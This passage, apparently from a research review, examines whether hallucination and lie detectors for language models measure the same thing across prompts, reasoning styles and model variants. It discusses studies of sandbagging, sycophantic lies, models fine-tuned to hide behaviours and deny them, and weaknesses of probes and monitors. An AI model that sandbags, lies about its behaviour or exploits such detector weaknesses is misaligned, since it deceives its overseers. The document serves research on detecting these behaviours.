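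Borsboom and colleagues simulated groups whose latent means differed by one standard deviation. The groups' true positive rates consistently differed by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the share of accepted candidates who were suitable differed by up to 20 points when the test was unreliable. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrects one of the original inequalities, which pointed the wrong way for groups with unequal variances. It also shows that the conflict arises for a broad family of distributions, not just normal ones, whenever the chance of acceptance rises with η.

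Setting a different cutoff for each group could reduce some of these differences. Many people consider this unfair when the groups are job applicants or students, but the objection matters little for detectors because prompts are not owed equal treatment. However, a monitor would need to know which condition a response came from, and in deployment users write prompts that fit none of the tested categories.

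Borsboom and colleagues suggest giving extra items to people who score close to the cutoff, to make the test more precise there. For a detector, this could mean running a probe that takes little compute on every response and drawing ten extra samples only when the probe's score is near the threshold. This approach would reduce the differences in error rates but not eliminate them.

### Recalibrating each condition

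Recalibration changes how an analyst interprets a score without changing the detector. To recalibrate a threshold, the analyst collects true answers from the new condition and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores for a 5% false positive rate, or the 99th for a 1% rate. The actual false positive rate will typically miss a 5% target by about 2 percentage points with 100 true answers and by about 0.7 with 1,000.

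The answers used to set a monitor's threshold have to come from the condition in which it will run. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested probes that detect unsafe prompts and found that a threshold set on unrelated harmless prompts produced too many false alarms on the XSTest prompts. When thresholds were set on half of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, the false alarm rate on the other half was close to the 5% target.

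According to the paper, this procedure works for any score, however poor, so hitting the target is not evidence of a probe's quality. At the recalibrated thresholds, one type of transferred probe caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts, while a logistic regression probe caught 50.7%. Recalibration has the same limit in the constructed example, where a new threshold fully corrects the intercept shift but raises the true positive rate only from 13% to 24% after the loading halves.

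To recalibrate probabilities, the analyst fits a separate logistic regression in each condition, predicting the labels from the detector's log odds. If only the base rate differs, changing the regression's intercept is enough. In the example with 50% and 10% false answers, the intercept falls by 2.2. If the gap shrinks from 1.5 to 1.0, the slope must also fall, because each extra point of score is weaker evidence of falsehood.

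Estimates of the intercept and slope are noisy when they are made separately for each condition from few labelled answers. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* used a multilevel model to estimate them for groups of patients, which pulls each group's estimates towards the average. This introduced some bias when slopes differed between groups, but the resulting estimates of ranking ability generally had a smaller total error. The same approach could help when there are many prompt styles and few labelled answers for each.

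Recalibration with a positive slope doesn't change the order of the scores within a condition, so it doesn't change the AUROC within that condition. For example, *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) divided a hallucination detector's raw outputs by 1.69 to make its probabilities less extreme, and the detector's accuracy didn't change. A poorly calibrated detector can therefore still be among the best at ranking. In *HalluScan* (2026), a score based on agreement among samples had the second-highest pooled AUROC of the methods tested, at 0.638, but when it gave a hallucination probability between 0.05 and 0.20, the actual rate was between 39% and 69%.

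### Flag rates

Researchers may also use the share of flagged answers to estimate how often a model misleads users. If 20% of answers are false under both prompts in the constructed example, the detector flags 12.8% of answers under prompt A but only 2.8% under prompt B, where the intercept is lower by 1. A reader could wrongly conclude that prompt B had removed more than three quarters of the false answers.

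The flag rate q depends on the share of false answers p and on both error rates:

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives the correct 20% with the rates measured under prompt B, but −5% with the rates from prompt A. That value is impossible, so the mistake is at least detectable.

The error is harder to notice when only the case mix differs. If the gap shrinks to 1.0, the detector flags 9.2% of answers, and using A's rates gives an estimate that 11% of answers are false, when 20% are. Because even a fully invariant detector can mislead in this way, the analyst needs labelled true and false answers from each condition. Choosing thresholds that flag the same share of all responses in each condition doesn't solve this, because the flag rates are then equal whatever the model does.

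### Requirements for each comparison

The table lists what each comparison requires. All of them also require labels that are equally accurate in every condition.

| Comparison | What it needs | What breaks it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC as a plain performance figure | Typical true and false answers from the condition, but no invariance | Test answers that are easier or harder than those in use | Test on representative answers and describe them |
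| Cause of a change in AUROC | The same case mix, to blame the detector; an equal θ/λ², to blame the cases | A change in both, or a loading change shared by all detectors | Put identical answers after both prompts, or compute AUROC with one condition's detector parameters and the other's case mix |
| Shared threshold | Equal intercepts, loadings and residual variances, and a similar case mix | An intercept shift, even if AUROC is unchanged | Set the threshold on true answers from each condition, then measure the true positive rate again |
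| Flag rates | Equal true and false positive rates | Any change in measurement or case mix | Measure both rates in each condition and solve for the share of false answers |
| Pooled AUROC | The same score distribution for true answers in every condition, and likewise for false answers | An intercept shift or a real change in η, which unequal base rates can make worse | Report AUROC within each condition, and pool only to evaluate a single shared threshold |
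| Predicted probabilities | The same probability of falsehood at each score | Different base rates or case mix, even with full invariance | Refit the calibration intercept and slope in each condition |

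## Comparing direct answers with step-by-step reasoning

Asking a model to reason before it answers changes both its answers and the detectors' scores, so a change in AUROC is hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues compared direct answers with three reasoning prompts, which told the model to think step by step, to split the question into subproblems, or to fit as many basic operations as possible into each step. They tested eight detectors on three question-answering datasets and one set of news summaries, using four models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They labelled each response in two ways, by matching its text to the reference answer and by comparing the meaning. Across all 768 configurations, reasoning lowered AUROC in 440.

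The published tables have no stated-confidence results for the DeepSeek model or the news summaries. They therefore hold 726 comparisons, and the 440 falls are 61% of these. Counting the falls separately for each detector gives:

| Detector | What it uses | Comparisons in which AUROC fell | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Certainty | The model's stated confidence | 42 of 54 | 78% |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | The model's own check of the response against sampled answers | 68 of 96 | 71% |
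| Sharpness | Token probabilities, adjusted for how concentrated the activations are | 68 of 96 | 71% |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 64 of 96 | 67% |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | Contradictions between the response and 20 sampled answers | 56 of 96 | 58% |
| Hidden Score | Spread of the activations within one response | 53 of 96 | 55% |
| EigenScore | Spread of the activations across 15 sampled answers | 48 of 96 | 50% |
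| Attention Score | Attention patterns within one response | 41 of 96 | 43% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning degrades self-evaluation most and has less effect on consistency methods, which compare several samples. The counts mostly support this. EigenScore fell in exactly half of its comparisons, as expected if reasoning had no overall effect on it. But the attention score, which needs no extra samples, fell least often. The effect also depends on the model. Stated confidence did worse in 34 of 36 comparisons on the two Llama models, but in only 8 of 18 on Mistral. A simple significance test on these counts would be misleading, because each direct-answer baseline appears in three comparisons and the same questions recur throughout.

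In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked to name Walter Matthau's first film. With the subproblem prompt, it claimed to rely on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0, although the answer was wrong. The correct title, *The Kentuckian*, still appeared in 3 of EigenScore's 15 samples and 1 of SelfCheckGPT's 20, so the consistency methods had some disagreement to detect. The jump in stated certainty is a failure of invariance if η is falsity, but if η is the model's uncertainty, the model may actually have become more certain and the detector may have worked correctly.

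The scores also shifted across whole datasets. Cheng and colleagues compared the hidden and attention scores of wrong answers with and without reasoning, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which tests for any difference between two distributions. The scores moved significantly (p < 0.01) towards values that indicate no hallucination. On Llama they also bunched together, which makes right answers harder to separate from wrong ones. This looks like a lower intercept, but reasoning also corrects some errors, and the remaining errors may have a different η.

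### Two sets of labels, two results

Whether step-by-step reasoning raises or lowers a detector's AUROC can depend on how the researchers decide which answers are wrong. AUROC fell in 243 of 363 comparisons (67%) with text-matching labels and in 197 of 363 (54%) with meaning-based labels. The table gives three detectors' AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on the HaluEval questions. In the table, "reasoned" means the plain step-by-step prompt.

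| Detector | Text matching, direct | Text matching, reasoned | Meaning, direct | Meaning, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Certainty | 0.754 | 0.625 | 0.651 | 0.696 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 0.623 | 0.691 | 0.557 | 0.508 |
| Perplexity | 0.658 | 0.679 | 0.598 | 0.641 |

With labels based on text matching, stated confidence gets much worse and SelfCheckGPT-NLI improves. Harder cases alone would have lowered both AUROCs, so the opposite results suggest a change in measurement. But with meaning-based labels, stated confidence improves and SelfCheckGPT-NLI gets worse. The model's measured accuracy also rose by much less with text matching (from 30% to 37%) than with meaning-based labels (from 40% to 77%).

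*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that could produce such conflicts. Labelling errors that are unrelated to a detector's scores add noise and, at worst, pull its AUROC towards 0.5. But if response length affects both the labels and the scores, the AUROC is biased in a consistent direction. The team evaluated eight uncertainty scores with seven labelling methods. In its usual form, ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, favoured short answers. Response length performed about as well as real uncertainty scores when the labels came from measures of word overlap or text similarity, but it ranked last when a language model judged the answers.

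A step-by-step prompt tends to lengthen answers, so it can change this bias even if the detector works as before. Llama, for example, often added phrases such as "Based on the above steps" to its answers. Cheng and colleagues compared their automatic labels with human judgements on 150 responses. The correlations were between 0.66 and 0.69 for all the methods, so they give little reason to prefer one set of labels over another. A replication could use a language model judge, but should check it against human labels separately for direct and reasoned answers.

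### The ARC-Challenge result

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this problem, because the label depends only on which option the model picks. In a pilot experiment, Cheng and colleagues used the probability of the chosen option as the detector, and read it after the reasoning if there was any. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 science questions. The results for Llama-3.1-8B with the plain step-by-step prompt were:

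| | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.50% | 97.67% |
| Wrong answers, approximately | 111 | 27 |
| Average entropy over the options, on the paper's scale | 23.96 | 6.63 |
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.774 |
| Standard error of the AUROC, approximately | 0.023 | 0.053 |

The error counts and standard errors are calculations from the published figures. For an AUROC of A with m wrong and n right answers, the Hanley–McNeil approximation gives

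SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ approximates the probability that two random wrong answers both look more suspect than one right answer, and Q₂ the probability that one wrong answer looks more suspect than two right ones. When there are far more right answers than wrong ones, the number of wrong answers largely determines the standard error. It more than doubles here because only about 27 errors remain.

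If the two samples were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.023² + 0.053²), or 0.058. The fall of 0.086 is about 1.5 times that. The 95% confidence interval would run from a rise of 0.03 to a fall of 0.20, so this result alone doesn't establish that reasoning made the detector worse. The same questions appear under both prompts, so the true standard error is probably somewhat smaller, but calculating it requires the scores for individual questions.

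Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, given other results in the pilot. On both Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek model, AUROC fell on all three multiple-choice datasets with all three reasoning prompts. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, Llama still got roughly 1,180 wrong after step-by-step reasoning. The AUROC for Llama on MMLU fell from 0.800 to 0.761, a smaller drop than on ARC-Challenge but about four standard errors by the same calculation.

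### Harder errors or a changed score

The fall has at least two plausible explanations. Reasoning may correct the answers the model was unsure about and leave the confident mistakes, which would be harder to catch with an unchanged detector. Or the score itself may now measure something different. Without reasoning, the detector uses P(a | x), the probability of answer a given question x. With reasoning, it uses P(a | x, z), which also depends on the reasoning text z. If z ends with the conclusion that option B is correct, the model will give B a high probability whether or not the argument is sound.

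Stated confidence has the same ambiguity. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before reasoning, which estimates whether the model will solve the problem, from confidence stated afterwards, which estimates whether a particular answer is correct. The paper treats the two as needing different training targets. If researchers ask for confidence before one answer and after another, they are comparing different measurements.

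For option probabilities, a researcher can restore comparability by sampling many reasoning texts and averaging:

P(a | x) = Σ P(z | x) P(a | x, z).

The result no longer depends on any one text. Detectors that sample whole answers do something similar, which may be one reason why consistency methods were less affected by step-by-step reasoning.

To separate harder errors from a changed score, one needs to know what happened to each question. The published totals fit many possibilities, including this constructed one:

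| Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1,054 |
| Wrong | Right | 91 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 |

The most useful questions are those on which the model chose the same option under both prompts. As with prefilled answers, a change in AUROC on this subset would suggest that the detector is responsible if η is falsity. Suppose all 20 repeated errors involve the same wrong option under both prompts. The analyst can then compute four AUROCs, whose pattern supports one explanation or the other. The first and last rows below match the published result, and the two middle rows are constructed.

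| Answers and scores | If the remaining errors are harder | If the score has changed |
|---|---|---|
| All direct answers, direct scores | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| Unchanged answers, direct scores | 0.785 | 0.855 |
| Unchanged answers, step-by-step scores | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| All step-by-step answers, step-by-step scores | 0.774 | 0.774 |

In the middle column, most of the fall occurs when the analyst leaves out the questions whose answers changed but keeps the direct-answer scores, so the detector already had trouble with the persistent errors before reasoning. In the right-hand column, the persistent errors were easy to detect before reasoning and become harder to detect only when the scores from step-by-step reasoning replace the direct-answer scores.

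With 20 errors, each AUROC on the subset would have a standard error of about 0.06, so ARC-Challenge is too small to settle the question. MMLU is more promising. The test is also less decisive if η is the model's uncertainty, because reasoning can make a model more certain of its answer without changing the answer.

### One sentence of reasoning

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B the same questions with three instructions that varied how much the models reasoned: output only the final answer, write one sentence of reasoning first, or think step by step. They probed several kinds of internal signal, including activations, attention patterns and token probabilities.

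On ARC and CommonsenseQA, the probes generally did worst with one sentence of reasoning. With long reasoning they recovered part of the loss, and some signals did as well as or better than they had with direct answers. The pattern was broadly similar on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions. But on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, reasoning improved both Gemma's accuracy and the probes' ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

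Srey and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because a one-sentence explanation adds formulaic words with little information about correctness, while a longer text contains more evidence. The difficulty of the remaining errors alone does not easily explain the pattern. Long reasoning should correct at least as many mistakes as a single sentence does, and so leave harder errors and a lower AUROC.

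The differences may be noisy, however. The team drew 1,000 ARC questions, kept a fifth of each dataset for testing, and ran these comparisons with one random seed. If a tenth of the 200 ARC test answers were wrong, an AUROC of 0.82 would have a standard error of about 0.06. The team also tested only one prompt wording for each amount of reasoning, so the one-sentence result could partly reflect that wording. Since the team treats the prompt as a choice about training data, it presumably refitted the probes for each prompt. If so, the results don't show whether a single probe's score means the same thing under different prompts.

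### Answer position

A direct response gives the answer right after the question, while a step-by-step response may give it after hundreds of tokens of the model's own text. A detector that reads the final tokens then reads them in a different context, and one that averages over the response includes many tokens outside the answer. Either effect can cause differential item functioning (DIF).

In a constructed example, an answer takes up four tokens, and a probe scores each of them 4 points higher when the answer is false. The other tokens carry no signal. If the direct response has eight tokens, a false response scores 2 points higher on average than a true one. If the reasoned response has 200 tokens, the difference is only 0.08 points, so the loading falls by a factor of 25. If the noise is independent between tokens, averaging over 25 times as many tokens also reduces its standard deviation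 by a factor of 5, so the signal is five times weaker relative to the noise. In practice, the reasoning contains some signal and neighbouring tokens share noise, so the loss could be smaller or larger.

Srey and colleagues tested this dilution hypothesis on Gemma's answers to StrategyQA. They had another language model mark the sentences that contributed nothing to the reasoning, then deleted these and ran the shortened text through Gemma again. This changed the AUROC considerably for several signals, but not in a consistent direction. In a separate test, they kept the full text but averaged only over the answer tokens. Some activation-based probes improved, while several based on probabilities became much worse.

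Reading only the answer gave mixed results, but it should have helped in every case if dilution were the whole explanation. This suggests that the earlier text also changes what the model represents at the answer tokens, which a different averaging rule can't undo. An analyst could test the effect of position separately by placing irrelevant text, as long as the reasoning, between the question and a direct answer. If this padding shifts a detector's scores as much as reasoning does, the content of the reasoning probably isn't the cause.

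### Response length

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) found that perplexity and average token entropy vary with response length, even though both divide by the number of tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B's translations, summaries and solutions to mathematics problems, both scores tended to fall as responses grew longer, so longer responses looked more certain. The probability of the whole response had the opposite bias, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1.

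In translation, length had almost no relation to quality, so the trend in the scores was misleading. Vashurin and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score u from the length L, and kept what was left over:

u′ = u − (αL + β).

On grade-school mathematics problems, a solution's length helps predict its quality, because harder problems need longer solutions and produce more errors. For such tasks, the team fitted a second line that predicts quality from length and also subtracted its prediction. This lowers the uncertainty score at lengths where quality tends to be high and keeps the part of the length trend that reflects real errors.

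Training can also lead models to write more when they are unsure. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, fine-tuned models only to state their confidence. After this training, the models gave longer answers and checked their own work when their confidence was low, and gave shorter answers otherwise. If η is uncertainty, removing every effect of length from these models' scores would also remove part of η.

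Direct answers and reasoned ones may also be hard to compare because their lengths may not overlap. If all direct answers have fewer than 20 tokens and all reasoned ones have more than 100, no direct answer can be matched with a reasoned one of the same length. A regression can still estimate the difference between prompts at equal length, but only by extending each condition's trend to lengths where that condition has no data. Fitting one line to both conditions can also attribute an effect of reasoning to length. It would be better to vary length within each condition, for example by asking for short and long explanations, and to correct only for the trend found within conditions.

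### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning makes a model's stated confidence more reliable. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts under several prompting methods. Some of the models rarely considered their confidence while reasoning, so the researchers forced them to. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) cites one study in which deeper reasoning made models more overconfident and another in which slow thinking improved their calibration. Srey and colleagues cite *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), which tested four prompting strategies, as evidence that the benefit is inconsistent.

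A change in accuracy can improve calibration without any change in the confidence scores. If Llama had stated 98% confidence in every ARC-Challenge answer, its calibration error would have been 7.5 percentage points without reasoning and 0.3 points with it. In both cases, its stated confidence would have been useless for finding the wrong answers. A study of reasoning should therefore report AUROC and accuracy alongside calibration.

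### What each invariance test could detect

If a study ran the full sequence of invariance tests on this comparison, each of the problems above should appear at a different point.

If option probability mostly reflects agreement with the reasoning text, while disagreement among samples still reflects uncertainty about the question, the two measures should correlate less strongly after reasoning. A single factor might then no longer fit the detectors' scores, which would be a configural failure. Dilution would reduce the loadings of detectors that average over the whole response but not of those that use only the answer, so the metric test should detect it. A length bias that lowers perplexity equally for right and wrong answers would appear in the scalar test as a lower intercept. All three tests would probably miss a shift shared by all the detectors.

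DIF analysis could then show whether the change is limited to certain questions. Simple factual questions are candidate anchors, because step-by-step reasoning adds little when a question only requires recall. Questions that require several steps seem more likely to show DIF. The anchors would still need checking, since a long preamble can change the scores even on simple factual questions.

### Direct answers can involve unseen reasoning

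Direct answering removes only the visible reasoning, although all of these comparisons treat it as the condition without reasoning. Srey and colleagues turned off thinking mode and used only the prompt to control how much the models wrote. Cheng and colleagues gave the DeepSeek model an empty thinking section and had it continue from there. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 67% this way, compared with 88% after step-by-step reasoning. Skipping the written reasoning clearly hurt accuracy, but the model may still have reasoned, because a model can carry out intermediate steps in its activations before it produces the first word of an answer.

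More capable models do more reasoning without writing it out. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a written chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts ordinary text more accurately. Some architecture changes had the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity.

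Even when a model answers directly, a probe may detect the results of reasoning that the model didn't write out. If newer models do more of this unwritten reasoning, probe results may differ less between the two prompts than they did for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that make up most of Cheng and colleagues' study. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison on each new model.

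## Comparing model variants and kinds of lying

An analyst can use the same frozen probe across prompts because the model's activation space doesn't change, but different models have different activation spaces. Qwen3-4B represents each token with 2,560 numbers and Llama 3.1 8B with 4,096. OLMo 3 7B also uses 4,096, but the hundredth number in OLMo has no particular relation to the hundredth in Llama. Researchers therefore usually train a new probe for each model, and each probe's scores have their own unit and zero point.

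### Scores without a common unit

A probe score of 5 could be higher than the score of any true answer in one model but below the average for true answers in another. A higher mean score in one model is therefore no evidence that it lies more, and a threshold chosen for one model is not valid for the other.

AUROC is still comparable, because it depends only on the order of the scores within each model, but the cases have to match. If η is falsity, both models can process the same true and false statements. If η is dishonesty, the questions should be ones both models can answer. Even then, the comparison is between two separately trained probes, and one may have had better training data.

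Uncertainty scores are also hard to compare across models. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, which varies between models. Entropy over ten sampled answers is measured in bits for every model, but one bit could correspond to a 30% error rate in one model and 60% in another.

To put two probes on one scale, the analyst needs anchor responses, which have the same η in both models. In a constructed example where η is falsity, the anchors are identical prefilled statements. The true ones average 1 on model A's probe and 6 on model B's, and the false ones average 3 and 14. A gap of 2 points on A corresponds to 8 points on B, so

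s_A = 1 + (s_B − 6)/4,

and a score of 10 on B is equivalent to 2 on A. Two groups of anchors always fit a straight line exactly, so they can set the scale but can't test it. For a test, the analyst could add false statements on another subject. If these average 1.8 on A, but their average on B converts to 2.9, the probes treat that subject differently.

Anchors are harder to find if η is dishonesty, because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. For example, a small model may believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, while a larger one correctly believes that it is Canberra.

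### Variants of one model

Fine-tuning a model leaves the size and layout of its activations unchanged, so a frozen probe can run on the new version without refitting. It sometimes works as well as a refitted one. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a truthfulness probe trained on the base version of Mistral 7B was 95.8% accurate on statements about cities in the instruction-tuned version, compared with 95.9% for a probe refitted on that version. On Spanish-English translations, the frozen probe was more accurate, at 88.8% compared with 84.1%.

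This stability doesn't extend to every token or every kind of falsehood. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied information about a text's authorship and found that probes trained on the base model still worked on the text's tokens after further training, but worked less well at the position where the model forms its answer. A lie detector applied to the answer is therefore more vulnerable to changes between model versions than one applied to a quoted statement.

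Ying and colleagues applied probes trained on other kinds of truth to lies told to please a user. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Chat training seems to have made the models represent sycophantic lies differently from other falsehoods. A factor analysis might then find one factor in the base model but two in the chat model, in which case configural invariance would fail.

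A higher AUROC after fine-tuning can also be misleading. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained five models on wrong answers. Probes for dishonesty had AUROCs of 0.725 to 0.838 before this training, which raised them by 0.162 to 0.275. The paper warns that the probes may be detecting traces of the fine-tuning itself, so the gain doesn't prove that the models represent honesty more clearly.

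### Rotating a probe into another model

Anchors can also carry a probe from one model's activation space to another's. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* did this for six models from four families, in all 30 ordered pairs. For each pair, the procedure was:

1. Run the same 600 unlabelled sentences through models A and B, and record the activation of the last token 60% of the way up each model.
2. Subtract each model's average over the 600 sentences.
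3. Find the rotation R that brings A's centred activations as close as possible to B's, without stretching any direction.
4. Turn A's probe weights w into Rw, and score a new activation h in model B as Rw·(h − μ), where μ is B's average over the anchors.

The rotated probes performed nearly as well as probes trained directly on B when the label was a property of the prompt. For unsafe prompts, the AUROCs were 0.97 for the rotated probe and 0.98 for the probe trained on B. For true and false statements, they were 0.82 and 0.87.

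These AUROCs show that the ranking carries over, but not that equal scores mean the same thing in both models. Comparing the scores of matched true and false statements in A and B, as in the constructed example, would test that. Thresholds set on unrelated prompts to give a 5% false alarm rate instead gave 27% with the native probe and 31% with the rotated one, so the rotation did not cause most of the excess.

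More flexible maps fit the 600 anchor sentences better than the rotation did, but they made the transfer worse. They shrank directions that hardly vary in neutral text, and the probes partly depend on those directions. Anchors that resembled the test material raised the AUROC for true and false statements to 0.857. This suggests that anchors for a lie detector should vary in truth or honesty.

Nyoma avoided the rotation by describing each response by its similarity to a set of anchor responses. With this method, a deception probe trained on one family of small models had an average AUROC of 0.933 on two other families, or 0.821 when the way of eliciting lies also changed. The 0.933 may be partly due to the role-play template that the lie prompts shared. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, a similarity-based method scored 0.61 on a new set of prompt-injection attacks, while the rotation scored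 0.85.

The rotated probes were least successful on sycophancy, where the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71. A response counted as sycophantic if the model changed its answer to match the user's opinion, so the same prompt could have different labels in different models. The models' labels agreed only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). These label differences explained 31% of the fall over all 300 prompts and 98.3% of it on the prompts where the user's opinion contradicted both models' answers. On those prompts, then, the probe's direction had transferred almost perfectly.

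### Detecting the model instead of the lie

Unequal base rates of lying can distort an AUROC pooled across models, just as they can distort one pooled across prompts. In a constructed example, model B produces 80% of the lies and model A produces 80% of the honest responses. A detector that only identifies which model wrote a response gives every response from B a score of 1 and every response from A a score of 0. Among all pairs of one lie and one honest response, 64% pair a lie from B with an honest response from A, and the detector ranks these correctly. In another 32%, both responses come from the same model and tie. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80, even though the detector performs at chance within each model.

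*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, presented at ICLR 2026) reports an extreme case of this. They trained probes to detect sandbagging from embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text. When the data mixed responses from several models, the probes caught 89% of the deceptive responses (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%). When the honest and deceptive responses came from the same model, the probes caught 2% (0% to 8%). The probes could also tell one model's honest text from another's.

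The team found a related confound in monitoring by a trusted language model. The monitor's suspicion correlated with answer correctness at −0.66, so its suspicion tended to be higher for wrong answers, whether or not they were deliberate. A weak model could therefore look more deceptive than a strong one just because it makes more mistakes.

Lin and colleagues recommend testing detectors on pairs of responses from one model, controlling for correctness, and checking whether the detector separates one set of honest text from another. They also tried a consistency-based detector, which caught 67% of cases at a 5% false positive rate. *Same Question, Different Lies* explains that a model that can't solve a problem should show the same confusion when the question is reworded, whereas a model that pretends it can't has to choose how to fail each time, and its choices may be inconsistent.

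### Prompted lies in 31 models

The broadest comparison between models comes from the AI Security Institute in Britain. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained and tested their detectors on one model at a time, so a detector could not succeed by recognizing the model. They used trivia questions, with 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that induced lies through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They tested four detectors:

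- The Apollo probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question about whether it lied. It resembles the follow-up probe that reversed under von Klinski and colleagues' personas.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and uses the probabilities of the two answers.
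- The reasoning judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the response and any written reasoning, but not the system prompt. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a flag.

The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models. The rank correlations with a published capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Individual models often depart from the trend:

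| Model | Capability index | Apollo | Did-You-Lie | Unrelated questions | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

Cooney and colleagues take the trend as some evidence that honesty becomes easier to detect in more capable models. But the test cases also differ between models. A more capable model answers more questions correctly, so its test set includes harder questions, and its lies may be more deliberate. If all the detectors reflect the same η, a wider gap in η between lies and honest answers would raise all four accuracies even if no detector had improved.

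But a change in the gap alone wouldn't change the detectors' ranking, which varies a lot across models. On Gemma 4 31B, the Apollo probe scores 0.95 and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.68, while on GLM-4.7 they are almost equal. Some of this variation could come from the thresholds, because balanced accuracy depends on them. Part of the judge's trend comes from three of the weakest models by the index, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning before answering and so give the judge little to read. The judge scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on these three and at least 0.74 on all the others.

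### A corrected threshold

Cooney and colleagues set thresholds for the two probes and the unrelated-questions classifier separately for each model, so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. While reproducing the original Apollo probe, they found a discrepancy in how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had set its threshold. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but the released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled over all the ordinary chats.

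When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold on response averages instead of pooled token scores, the true positive rate at 1% false positives fell from 96% to 73.2% on the role-playing data. The corrected threshold must therefore be higher, which is surprising because averages usually vary less than single-token scores. Short responses could explain this, since they can have high averages but contribute few tokens to the pool. The correction doesn't affect the probe's AUROC.

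### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues also wanted lies that came from training, so they built 13 models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, covering seven hidden behaviours. One model assumes that the user is a woman, one makes up citations about AI safety, and another deliberately fails mathematics questions asked in English. For each model, the team wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour, collected responses under it, had another model edit them, and fine-tuned on the results without the system prompt. The trained models discuss the behaviour in their reasoning but deny it in their answers.

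The detectors did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. The table gives medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe has an AUROC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy is 0.52, which is close to chance. If its scores are roughly normal with equal spread in both classes, that AUROC allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold, so much of the shortfall seems to come from a misplaced threshold. The Did-You-Lie probe has the same AUROC, so its advantage on the trained models comes mostly from its threshold rather than from ranking responses better.

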